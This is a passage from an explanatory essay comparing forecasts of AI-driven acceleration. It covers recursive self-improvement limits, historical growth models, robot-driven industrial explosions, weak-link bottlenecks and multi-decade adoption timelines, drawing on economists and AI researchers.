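### Why each round takes time

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI to become literally infinite, and thinks a model with a singularity can still describe part of the path well. He mainly objects that the usual equation assumes every improvement feeds back instantly. But researchers have to find an idea, test it and often train a new model before that model can help find the next idea. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

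With a fixed generation time, ability stays finite at every date, however large the improvements are, because only a finite number of rounds fit before that date and each adds a finite amount. With *r* = 2, *k* = 1 and a starting level of 2, instant feedback makes ability infinite after half a year. If each round instead takes a year and adds the square of the current level, ability goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after four years. This growth is still super-exponential, since the yearly increase rises from 200% to about 180,000%.

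A singularity therefore requires the rounds to shrink fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Rounds of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on do this, because they total one year, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on don't, because their total grows without limit. If the rounds do shrink fast enough, even small improvements are enough, provided that they add up without limit.

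Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. A successor to today's chipmaking machines could take decades to develop, and a better method of training takes months. An AI can redesign the software tools around itself in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes it good at research, so the gains would soon run out. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds that the length of the development cycle limits how far the feedback can amplify progress. In that model, a burst can end because further research becomes too difficult, before AI gets near any absolute ceiling.

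### A burst with a speed limit

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985, which Ord discusses. Suppose AI does the research needed to double the speed of computers, and then runs on the faster computers. The first doubling takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years (2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …), by which point computing speed is infinite.

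Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because factories need that long to make new chips:

| Years since the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 3.875 | 32 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | | 512 |
| 6 | | 8,192 |

With a three-month minimum for each round, speed ends up doubling four times a year, which is sixteenfold annual growth. This growth is exponential, though extremely steep, whereas without the minimum speed would reach infinity in a finite time. The rate also depends on the gain from each round, and if each brought a fourfold gain instead of a doubling, growth would be 256-fold a year.

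Ord considers a path like this plausible for AI as a whole. At first people do the research, and AI's ability grows exponentially at human speed. AI then shortens each round of research, so the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at machine speed. Finally, ability approaches a ceiling and the curve flattens, like the top of an S.

As with the limits on energy use, a much higher ceiling adds little time. In Solomonoff's example with the three-month minimum, a millionfold increase takes about 7.75 years. A ceiling a thousand times higher adds only two and a half years. (Growth would slow down near the ceiling, so both would take somewhat longer in practice.)

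As with the S-curve, forecasters would be surprised when the growth rate changed. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first two years of the example would expect a speed of 4 after four years, but the actual speed would be 32. Years later, a forecaster who expected sixteenfold growth to continue would be surprised when it ended.

A much milder speed-up could also be disruptive. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and then sped it up no further, each year would bring a decade of ordinary AI progress.

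### How high the ceilings are

Ord lists six limits at which an explosion might stop, but he doesn't quantify how far off they are. Other sources give rough estimates for some of them.

- Intelligence itself has limits. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments, could lose an unbalanced game and couldn't predict every chaotic system. On narrow tasks with a perfect answer, AI may already be there, while for science in general the limit could be very far away.
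- Resources limit how much intelligence anyone can build. MacAskill and Moorhouse put human energy production at about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, which leaves room for a 10,000-fold increase. Solar farms in space could capture over a billion times as much again.
- The best possible silicon chip may still fall far short of what physics allows. At the recent pace of 1.4-fold a year, even a tenfold gain in computing power per dollar would take seven years. A quick software explosion might end before chips came near their limit.
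- The best possible neural network may also fall short of the best possible algorithm. Today's AI seems to have a great deal of room here, perhaps 100,000-fold or more.
- Training data may lack what AI needs to learn some skills, especially knowledge that people find hard to put into words. For those skills, the ceiling could be close to today's level.
- The first AI to improve itself may have flaws that stop the process early. A system could become too complicated to improve further, for example, and that could happen at almost any level.

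The figure of 100,000 comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse, who compare the roughly 10^24 operations that a human brain performs by adulthood with the 10^29 they expected for training GPT-6, and suppose that GPT-6 would be about as capable as a person. Training runs have since been smaller than they expected, and if a Claude model trained with 10^26 operations matched a person, the gap would be only a hundredfold. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think the best algorithms would be far more efficient than the brain, partly because people see about 10,000 times less data in a lifetime than would be ideal for a brain of that size.

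If algorithms can still improve 100,000-fold, they will reach that limit in about ten and a half years at a rate of threefold a year, or in about four years at sixteenfold a year. Progress could also stop much sooner. If the plateau is equally likely to come at any doubling before the 100,000-fold mark, it comes on average after about eight doublings, or a 300-fold gain.

Different skills could reach their ceilings at different times. Ord points out that an AI's time horizon, as METR measures it, could become infinite if the AI were perfectly reliable at the kinds of task tested. The same AI might still be poor at learning on the job or at creative work. For instance, mathematics and programming could level off in the early 2030s while management and scientific judgement kept improving for another decade.

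Some ceilings would also be temporary. If an explosion stopped at the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, a new kind of chip or algorithm could start another. People living through the plateau couldn't be sure how long it would last.

### Life after AI levels off

Technology could keep changing quickly long after AI stopped improving, because the AI researchers would keep working. The equation that MacAskill and Moorhouse use can be used to estimate how long this might last. In their conservative case, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for ten years. If it then stays constant, technology at first advances about 40 times as fast as today. As ideas get harder to find, the pace falls to 18 times today's after one year, 6 times after five years and 3 times after ten. It takes about 32 years to return to today's pace.

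On these figures, the first ten years bring about 300 years' worth of progress and the next ten about 85. The first decade is much faster, as the ceiling view predicts, but change is still rapid in the second. The estimate ignores physical bottlenecks, such as factories and robots taking longer to build than software. These would probably lower the peak and push some of the change into later years.

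Politics might take even longer to settle down. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and that superintelligent advice might not speed this up much. Societies would also have to decide what rights digital minds should have and who may use resources in space. Some of the most disruptive inventions, such as machines that assemble objects atom by atom, would probably arrive late in the burst, leaving little time to deal with them before AI levelled off.

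Still, a plateau would remove one major source of uncertainty. A school could design a course or a government could write a law without wondering whether next year's AI would make it obsolete. Rival companies would have time to catch up with the leader, so buyers would know roughly what any system could do. Change would continue, but more of it would come from people putting a familiar technology to use.

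### Whether the burst would come before 2036

The decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe starts soon after AI reaches parity with human researchers, which they think is likely by about 2045. If parity came in 2030, the decade of fastest change would run to 2040, and if it came in 2045, to 2055. Their argument could therefore hold even if the years up to 2036 were fairly ordinary. But they also think an intelligence explosion may well begin within a decade, and METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed makes an early start more plausible.

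AI could automate its own development before it reached parity in research as a whole, because software research needs few laboratories. In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, the explosion comes within six years of the full automation of software research. If it took all six years, that automation would have to arrive by about 2030 for the explosion to come before the end of 2036. In Todd's medium scenario, AI can replace human programmers only in the early 2030s, which would put the peak in the second half of that decade.

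The minimum doubling time matters as much as the starting date. Suppose the first two-year doubling in Solomonoff's example begins in January 2027 and the ceiling is a million times the starting level. Computing speed reaches the ceiling in autumn 2034 with a three-month minimum, at the beginning of 2039 with a six-month minimum, and in 2048 with a one-year minimum. In the last case, speed never more than doubles in a year, and growth continues for two decades, which is too long to call a short burst.

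## The view that each acceleration leads to another

In the slowest version of Solomonoff's example, growth lasts until 2048 because each round takes a year. The continuing-acceleration view relies on similar delays. AI can rewrite software in days, but mines, factories and power stations take years to build, so the physical world might change fastest in the late 2030s or the 2040s. People who hold this view also point out that growth sped up several times in the distant past, and they see no reason the next acceleration should be the last.

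### More people, more ideas

The classic evidence is in the economist Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which covers a million years. Kremer reasoned that a larger population should make faster technological progress because it has more potential inventors, and an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. For most of history, that progress fed more people instead of making each person richer, and the extra people then made more inventions.

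In the model, output per person is *Ap^(α−1)*. Here *A* is the level of technology, *p* is the population, and *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects the fixed supply of land, which makes each extra farmer add less food than the one before. Technology grows at the rate *gp*, where *g* is how productive each person is at research. If output per person stays near subsistence, population has to grow 1/(1−*α*) times as fast as technology, which gives

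*growth rate of population = gp / (1 − α)*

A population twice as large therefore grows twice as fast, and each doubling takes half as long as the last. This is the feedback equation for AI research with *r* = 2, except that people do the inventing. Kremer's population figures follow the pattern roughly:

| Year | People (millions) | Yearly growth from then on | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
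| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 233,000 years |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 15,000 years |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 500 years |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 1,240 years |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 280 years |
| 1750 | 720 | 0.45% | 155 years |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 83 years |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 34 years |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 38 years |

The trend is noisy, and population growth was slower in AD 1 than a thousand years earlier. But across all 37 periods in the data, each extra billion people went with about 0.52 percentage points more growth a year. This relationship predicts 0.85% for 1900, close to the actual 0.83%.

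Kremer also found a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. Regions with more land could hold more people, so under Kremer's model they should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then Australia. Tasmania lacked even bone needles and fire-making, and the people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. Five regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size, but their order matches the model's prediction.

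The pattern broke in the 1960s, when population growth began to slow because richer people have fewer children. In 1960 three engineers, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, had extended the old trend and concluded, presumably in jest, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

AI could restart the old feedback loop between output and population. Extra output no longer leads people to have more children, but companies can spend it on more chips, which can run more AI researchers. The number of AI researchers can grow much faster than the human population.

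Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a similar curve to world output since 10,000 BC, allowing for random shocks such as epidemics. In this model, each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%, and the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047. Roodman takes this as a sign that output may greatly increase, most plausibly because of AI, or that the world economy is less stable than it looks. But the economy has already fallen behind the curve. Without the shocks, output on a curve this steep that reaches infinity in 2047 would have grown by about 6.5% a year in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average growth rate of only 3.7% a year.

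### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson describes the same history as a few long stretches of steady growth with a jump between them. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used 54 estimates of world output over two million years. Most come from the economist Brad De Long, who worked out early output from population by assuming that people's consumption had hardly changed. For the oldest dates, Hanson substituted newer population estimates, drawn partly from genetics. The model that he prefers has three modes:

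| Mode | Doubling time | Date it became dominant | Doublings of world output it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 |

The economy grew about 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. If the next jump is of similar size, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In Hanson's illustration, the faster growth first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

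Hanson points out that a farmer's forecast of industrial growth would have sounded as absurd as a weekly doubling of the economy does now. He suggests that a faster mode of growth may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or some key technology becomes cheap enough. That would explain why growth can stay steady for centuries and then jump.

The model is much less informative about when the jump will come. Its sample dates run from 1976 to 2120, depending on which past mode the present one resembles and how one counts its doublings. Hanson's 2004 essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* puts the jump within about 70 years. Hanson also tested the model on data up to 1900. It forecast that the economy would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, when it actually grew 37-fold, and put the arrival of industry around 2060 instead of 2020.

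Growth since Hanson wrote has not supported this view. The economy was then doubling about every 15 years, and it should have sped up toward the 6.3-year doubling time as industry became dominant. But the doubling up to 2019 took 19 years.

Even if Hanson is right, the acceleration won't last long, because he expects the economy to reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades of the next jump. His view differs from the ceiling view mainly in the date of the burst, which by his estimates could easily fall in the 2060s or 2070s.

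### Kurzweil's law

The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues more broadly, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), that each stage of evolution or technology provides the tools for the next, so progress keeps getting faster. Every method eventually reaches its limits, he says, and another replaces it. His evidence is a list of milestones, from the first cells to the World Wide Web, and a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years until 1966 and every year by 2001.

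Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He seems to have counted each decade at its final speed, which gives 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second, and 10,240 in the tenth, for a total of 20,460. If the speed rose smoothly, the total would be nearer 15,000. Half of the century's progress would come in its last decade. If Kurzweil's estimate is right, 2027 to 2036 would bring half as much change as the decade after it, so it could not be the fastest.

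The milestones are weak evidence, because people remember the recent past in more detail. Suppose someone lists one important event from 10 years ago, one from 100 years ago, one from 1,000 and so on, back to the origin of life. The gaps between events shrink tenfold at each step, so progress seems about to become infinite. But someone making the same kind of list in AD 100 would have reached the same conclusion. Karnofsky gives a real example in *This Can't Go On*. Isaac Asimov's history of science and discovery starts four million years ago, but 553 of its 654 pages cover the years after 1500. Karnofsky admits that such books may favour recent events, but thinks the overall impression is right because economic growth shows a similar pattern.

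The chart of computers is better evidence, since anyone can check a machine's speed and price. Kurzweil was right that computing would keep improving, but probably wrong that its growth rate would keep rising. By Nesov's figure, the computing power that a dollar buys now grows about 1.4-fold a year, doubling about every two years, as it did in the 1950s. The comparison is rough because the two series measure different hardware.

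### Steady growth and unreliable data

Growth in the richest countries is the most serious problem for this account of history. Income per person in the United States has risen by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, and the rate has stayed steady through the arrival of electricity, antibiotics and the internet. The country's population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. If income per person grew at its average rate in both decades, growth in total output slowed from about 4.6% a year to 2.4%.

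Roodman replies that steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration. Standard economic models produce it only by assuming that some input, such as population, grows at a fixed rate. If every input can grow with the economy, output almost never grows steadily. Two centuries of steady growth might therefore be a temporary departure from a much longer acceleration, or the start of a slowdown. Roodman's reply shows that economists shouldn't take steady growth for granted, but it gives no reason to expect the departure to end soon, so that reason has to come from AI.

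Productivity may even grow more slowly than an exponential. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that it rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages. An index that starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year grows by 2% in the first year, but by only 1% once it reaches 200. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds strong evidence for this across countries and periods, and shows that professional forecasts fit it too. But Philippon also finds that the yearly gain stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Those steps look a little like Hanson's jumps, and the pattern doesn't rule out another.

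The early data are also poor. Kremer's population figures before 200 BC come from archaeology and anthropology, not censuses. De Long (1998), in *Estimating World GDP*, notes that most long-run estimates agree closely but that this doesn't make them correct. For 5000 BC, one estimate is eight times as high as the others. Hanson used many of the same population figures as Kremer, so their results are far from independent.

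Kremer has a good answer to the concern about random errors in the population estimates. If an estimate for one date is too low, growth after that date looks too high, so small populations appear to grow quickly, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. He also got similar results from three other sets of estimates. Neither point rules out a mistake that all the historians made.

Forecasts from these curves have a bad record, and Roodman's date of 2047 deserves little more trust than the dates that have already passed. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* shows that the predicted date of infinite growth depends heavily on the period used. Data from AD 0 to 500 put it between 1700 and 2000, data from 500 to 1000 around 2100, and data from 1300 to 1950 in the late twentieth century. The curve of this type that best fit Hanson's data reached infinity in 2004.

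Growth has sped up enormously at least twice, with farming and with industry. That is enough reason to take the possibility of a third acceleration seriously, though two examples are too few to predict when it would happen.

### Robots that build robots

A stronger argument for later disruption is that AI could let factories make their own workers. Today's factories can make everything else they need. If AI could control robots as well as people control their bodies, robots could do the workers' jobs, and the economy could grow as fast as factories and robots could build more of themselves.

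Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought call this an industrial explosion. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, describe three stages:

1. AI directs human workers and makes them more productive.
2. Robots replace the workers. With today's physical technology and AI that does all the mental work, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots and their factories could double about once a year.
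3. Machines build things at the scale of molecules and double in days or weeks. This estimate comes from the way costs fall as production grows, and from how quickly living things reproduce.

*When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, also discusses weekly doubling times and the natural resources that could limit them. The comparison with biology is loose. One reader of the original article asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible rate, since a designed machine might beat it. Another critic, David Manheim, thought the first stage might be faster than estimated, because the best human workers could be many times better than average and AI could bring others closer to their level. Both objections suggest that growth could be faster. But no one has built a molecular factory that copies itself, so the last stage is much more speculative than the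 second.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also finds that output could double in about a year, or in well under two years if construction takes time. The calculation is easier to check and assumes no new technology. It uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, together with the equipment each one needs. A method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann then gives the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow if it made its own workers.

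The result depends mostly on reinvestment. Suppose, as a simplified example with made-up numbers, that $100 of machinery makes $80 of goods a year, and $10 of the machinery wears out. If the owners put all $80 into new machines, their stock grows by 70% a year and doubles in about 16 months. If they consume four-fifths, as Americans do now, they reinvest $16. Replacing worn-out machines takes $10 of that, so the stock grows by 6% a year and takes 12 years to double. People accept the slower rate today because there would be nobody to staff extra factories.

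Robots would make those factories worth building. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Many objections to the calculation make surprisingly little difference:

- If the economy reinvests only half its output, it doubles every 20 months.
- If people still have to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 can move to it. Production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of them.
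- If the economy gives up fossil fuels at today's costs, the doubling time is closer to two years than one.
- If one country bans the robots, others can still build them and become much richer.

The first requirement is AI that can do the mental and physical work, and Binder doesn't think today's systems are close. The start would then be slow, because the world has few robots and few of the machines that make them. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production had been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most of the robots were for research and marketing.

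Denain and Rivière considered what would happen if demand for humanoid robots jumped at the end of 2027. Factories have sped up a great deal in past emergencies. During the Second World War, the yearly growth of American fighter-plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. But a new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China and over two years in most Western countries. Robots also need precision gears called reducers at their joints, and the world's current output of some types would supply only 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. Billions of people do physical work, so even 10 million robots would do only a small part of it. The estimate leaves out robots that help to build robots, which would matter more once many robots were at work.

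Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years after AI becomes capable enough, and again in another two. If it then doubled every year, the timing would be as follows:

| Capable AI arrives at the start of | Growth in electricity by the end of 2036 | Growth from 2037 to 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 64-fold | 1,024-fold |
| 2030 | 8-fold | 1,024-fold |
| 2033 | 2-fold | 512-fold |

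The second decade is faster in every row. In the first row, growth would end around 2044 at the limit set by the sunlight that reaches Earth, about 10,000 times today's energy use. Even so, the second decade would bring about 156-fold growth, compared with 64-fold in the first. So if AI transforms industry, the greatest physical change will probably come after 2036, even if the AI itself arrives soon.

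In Binder's account, the build-up would be turbulent as well as fast. Investors would compete for scarce machinery, so the prices of physical goods would rise before they fell. More people might work in factories during the boom, then be replaced by robots a few years later. Military power would also shift, because if economies doubled every year, a country two years ahead could produce four times as many weapons as a rival.

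### Fast change that feels ordinary

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects this acceleration to continue without upheaval. His June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* describes robots that mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories to make more robots. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he also expects people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes. He thinks that living through the change will feel "impressive but manageable" because people quickly come to treat each new wonder as routine.

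"Singularity" here means a period when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. Kurzweil expected human-level AI around 2029 and, around 2045, a merger of people and computers that would be a clear break from the past. In July 2026, Altman said that "we are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*), while daily life still looked fairly normal.

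Altman writes that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. For example, if capability doubles yearly and stands at 32, it gained 31 over the past five years and will gain 992, or 32 times as much, over the next five. Five years later, the same ratio will hold between the next five years and the previous five. People who coped with one such period might therefore cope with the next. But this argument assumes a constant growth rate, and Altman also says that robots building robots would change the rate of progress. If the rate rises, each five-year period will be harder to absorb than the last.

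In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that people loved their families in 1000 BC too, so the comparison sets a very low bar for continuity. He adds that people can't adapt to something that kills them, or outcompete a machine that does every job better. Altman's main evidence is that people got used to the AI of 2020 to 2025, which mostly worked as their tool. This is a reason to expect people to adapt to new products, but it is little evidence of how they would cope with AI that can replace them.

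### Why the acceleration has to end

Even ordinary growth can't last, as Karnofsky shows with a simple calculation. An economy that grows by 2% a year for 8,200 years becomes about 3 × 10^70 times as large. The galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Faster growth gets there sooner:

| Growth | Time until the economy is 3 × 10^70 times as large |
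|---|---|
| 2% a year | 8,200 years |
| 30% a year | 620 years |
| Doubling every year | 234 years |
| Doubling every month | 20 years |
| Doubling every two weeks | 9 years |

(The 30% figure is log(3 × 10^70) / log 1.3.) Some readers replied that creating more value doesn't have to use more matter, since creative people could keep making life better with the same resources. Karnofsky addressed this objection in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. The objection is hard to reconcile with the numbers, because if the population stayed constant, each person's income would have to be worth 3 × 10^70 times as much as today's.

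So growth has to slow at some point, and acceleration has to end before that. But the argument does not give a useful date. An economy could grow by 30% a year for six centuries before it hit this limit. Only the growth in the last row, which is about as fast as Hanson's next mode, would reach it by 2036, and by then nobody could have travelled more than nine light-years to collect the atoms.

Karnofsky concludes that the twenty-first century will probably be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time. That conclusion doesn't single out any decade.

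Even a nearer limit on growth is too far away to settle whether the next ten years will be the most turbulent. Energy use would take about 465 years to equal all the sunlight that reaches Earth if it grew 2% a year, and 35 years if it grew 30% a year. To get there by the end of 2036, it would have to multiply by 2.5 every year from January 2027.

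## The view that disruption will be spread over several decades

Those who expect slow disruption think that putting AI to use will take decades, however fast AI itself improves. Even if an AI could design a better factory in an afternoon, somebody would still have to build and run it. The best-known case for this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They mean that AI will spread in the way those did, and that people can stay in control of it.

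### Four stages, each with its own speed

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to a changed economy into four stages. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank give each stage its own measure and its own speed limits:

| Stage | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing methods | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Building products | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Products need more reliability than demonstrations do |
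| Early adoption | Surveys | People need time to learn, and risky uses need safety checks |
| Adaptation | Economic statistics | Firms have to reorganise, and laws and norms have to change |

A benchmark score is therefore evidence only about the first stage. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan reported that models' accuracy had risen sharply over about two years while their reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks is easy to use if it always succeeds at the same 70%, but if any task might fail, somebody has to check them all.

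The last stage is the slowest because no person or firm can complete it alone. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay. Medicine has a similar problem. AI may find promising drugs quickly, but clinical trials can need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years.

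One part of the original argument now looks weaker. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, the argument was that each round of AI progress would have to wait until the last one was widely deployed, because AI needs experience of real work to learn from. Self-driving cars did develop this way, over decades. But language models have improved much faster, partly because they can practise on problems with checkable answers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so their case for gradual disruption now rests on the stages that come after capabilities improve.

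Narayanan agrees that AGI has arrived in one sense, because today's models could do a great deal of economically valuable work if people removed the obstacles around them. He thinks removing those obstacles may take "a couple of decades" and that no single model release will do it.

### How one slow step limits the whole

In Todd's example, AI does half of a software engineer's job ten times as fast. If the job used to take ten hours, it now takes 5.5 (half an hour for AI's part and five hours for the rest), so it goes only 1.8 times as fast. In general, if AI does a share *p* of the work *k* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

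*1 / (1 − p + p/k)*

If AI instantly does a share *p* of a job, the whole job gets done 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. That is ten times as fast when AI does 90% of the work and a hundred times as fast when it does 99%. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest was deciding what to build, then testing, maintaining and taking responsibility for it. Even if AI wrote and debugged code instantly, the whole job would get done only 1.5 times as fast.

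Economists call the slow steps "weak links". The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986 because one rubber seal failed, and the quality of the other parts couldn't make up for it. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who observes that an office worker now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Office workers' productivity has risen by far less.

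Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a model of the whole economy on this idea. Its most important number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, the economy needs every task in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels. At 1 or above, unlimited output from a single task would make total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, so every task is essential. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy, total output is multiplied by

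*(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))*

where *σ* is the elasticity. Infinitely good software, at 2% of the American economy, would raise output by less than 1%. Infinitely productive AI for all office-type work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise it by less than a fifth.

| Share of work that AI does instantly | Speed-up of a single job | Output of the economy (elasticity 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
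| One third | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 2.7 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 3.6 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 7.2 times |

The last column is so much lower because it assumes that the other tasks produce no more than before. Within a single job, the worker spends the saved time on whatever AI can't do. But Jones and Tonetti's calculation doesn't account for office workers moving into nursing or construction when they lose their tasks to AI. Binder estimates that production could grow 20-fold with people still doing one task in 20, assuming that all these office workers do move. The truth is presumably in between, and closer to Binder's figure the longer people have to retrain.

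### Slow growth followed by fast growth

To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti first measured past automation by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines had taken them over. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines also improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. In the computer industry, the gap was 9.5 points.

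The model then adds a feedback loop in which automation speeds up research, which leads to more automation. If AI only continues the pattern of automation in private business, growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above the old trend. If the whole economy automates like the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always require people.

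These paths depend heavily on uncertain data. Jones and Tonetti call their measurement of automation "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half the rate obtained from ChatGPT, the machines' 3.6-point advantage could be as small as 0.1 points. The faster path also starts from growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the real trend. The results have also changed between versions. In early March 2026, Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* quoted figures from the paper in which output was only 4% higher by 2040, with an explosion perhaps detectable after 2100. By July, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the fastest path had growth of 13% in 2040.

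Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because AI may automate tasks sooner than in the scenarios Jones and Tonetti consider. This objection is serious because weak links determine how much growth a given amount of automation brings, but the model's speed of automation is based on past automation. An economist could accept the argument about weak links and still expect AI to remove them quickly.

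Weak links also don't imply that change will be evenly spread. Suppose AI takes over another 5% of a job each year and does that part instantly. The job goes twice as fast after ten years, four times as fast after 15, ten times after 18 and twenty times after 19. The pace of automation is steady, but most of the gain comes at the end. If the process began in January 2027, output per worker would double by the end of 2036 and then rise another tenfold in the next nine years.

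In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones likewise argues that economic growth speeds up only after AI has removed the vast majority of weak links. Bottlenecks could therefore make the coming decade calmer and a later one more disruptive, which supports the continuing-acceleration view.

Long-run growth then depends on whether the last few tasks can be automated. Jones and Tonetti's examples include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. But in the slower calibration, the paths with and without such tasks are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so during that time no one could tell from growth figures alone which path the economy was on.

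### Erdil's forecast and how it has fared

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, used revenue to reach a similar timescale. Erdil's median estimate was about 20 years until AI could do all remote work (any job a person can do from home), with a 30% chance that it would happen within ten.

Erdil valued the world's remote work at about $20 trillion a year and estimated that Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven to eight years if it kept growing at its recent exponential rate. But Erdil expected growth to slow, as it had for internet companies. Their revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since.

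So far AI revenue has grown faster than this forecast implied. Erdil said it would be surprising if the industry's revenue kept at least doubling every year for eight years. Frontier companies' revenue growth sped up to 5.5-fold a year in 2026. But less than two of the eight years have passed, and the internet boom lasted a decade, so the forecast could still come true.

Erdil was more accurate about revenue per chip. It had been flat since ChatGPT appeared, and he expected it to stay roughly flat until AI had automated much of the economy. If the leading companies' computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, their revenue per unit of computing power is rising by nearly 40% a year, a clear but not dramatic increase.

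He also compared chips with brains. As AI takes on tasks that people are naturally good at, its speed advantage shrinks. Computers do arithmetic billions of times as fast as people, but Erdil put their advantage at only 1,000 times in translation and less than ten times in the research that AI agents did in 2025. He therefore guessed that AI would need about as much computing power as all human brains combined, or roughly 10^25 operations a second. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips provided 4 × 10^21, or 1/2,500 of that.

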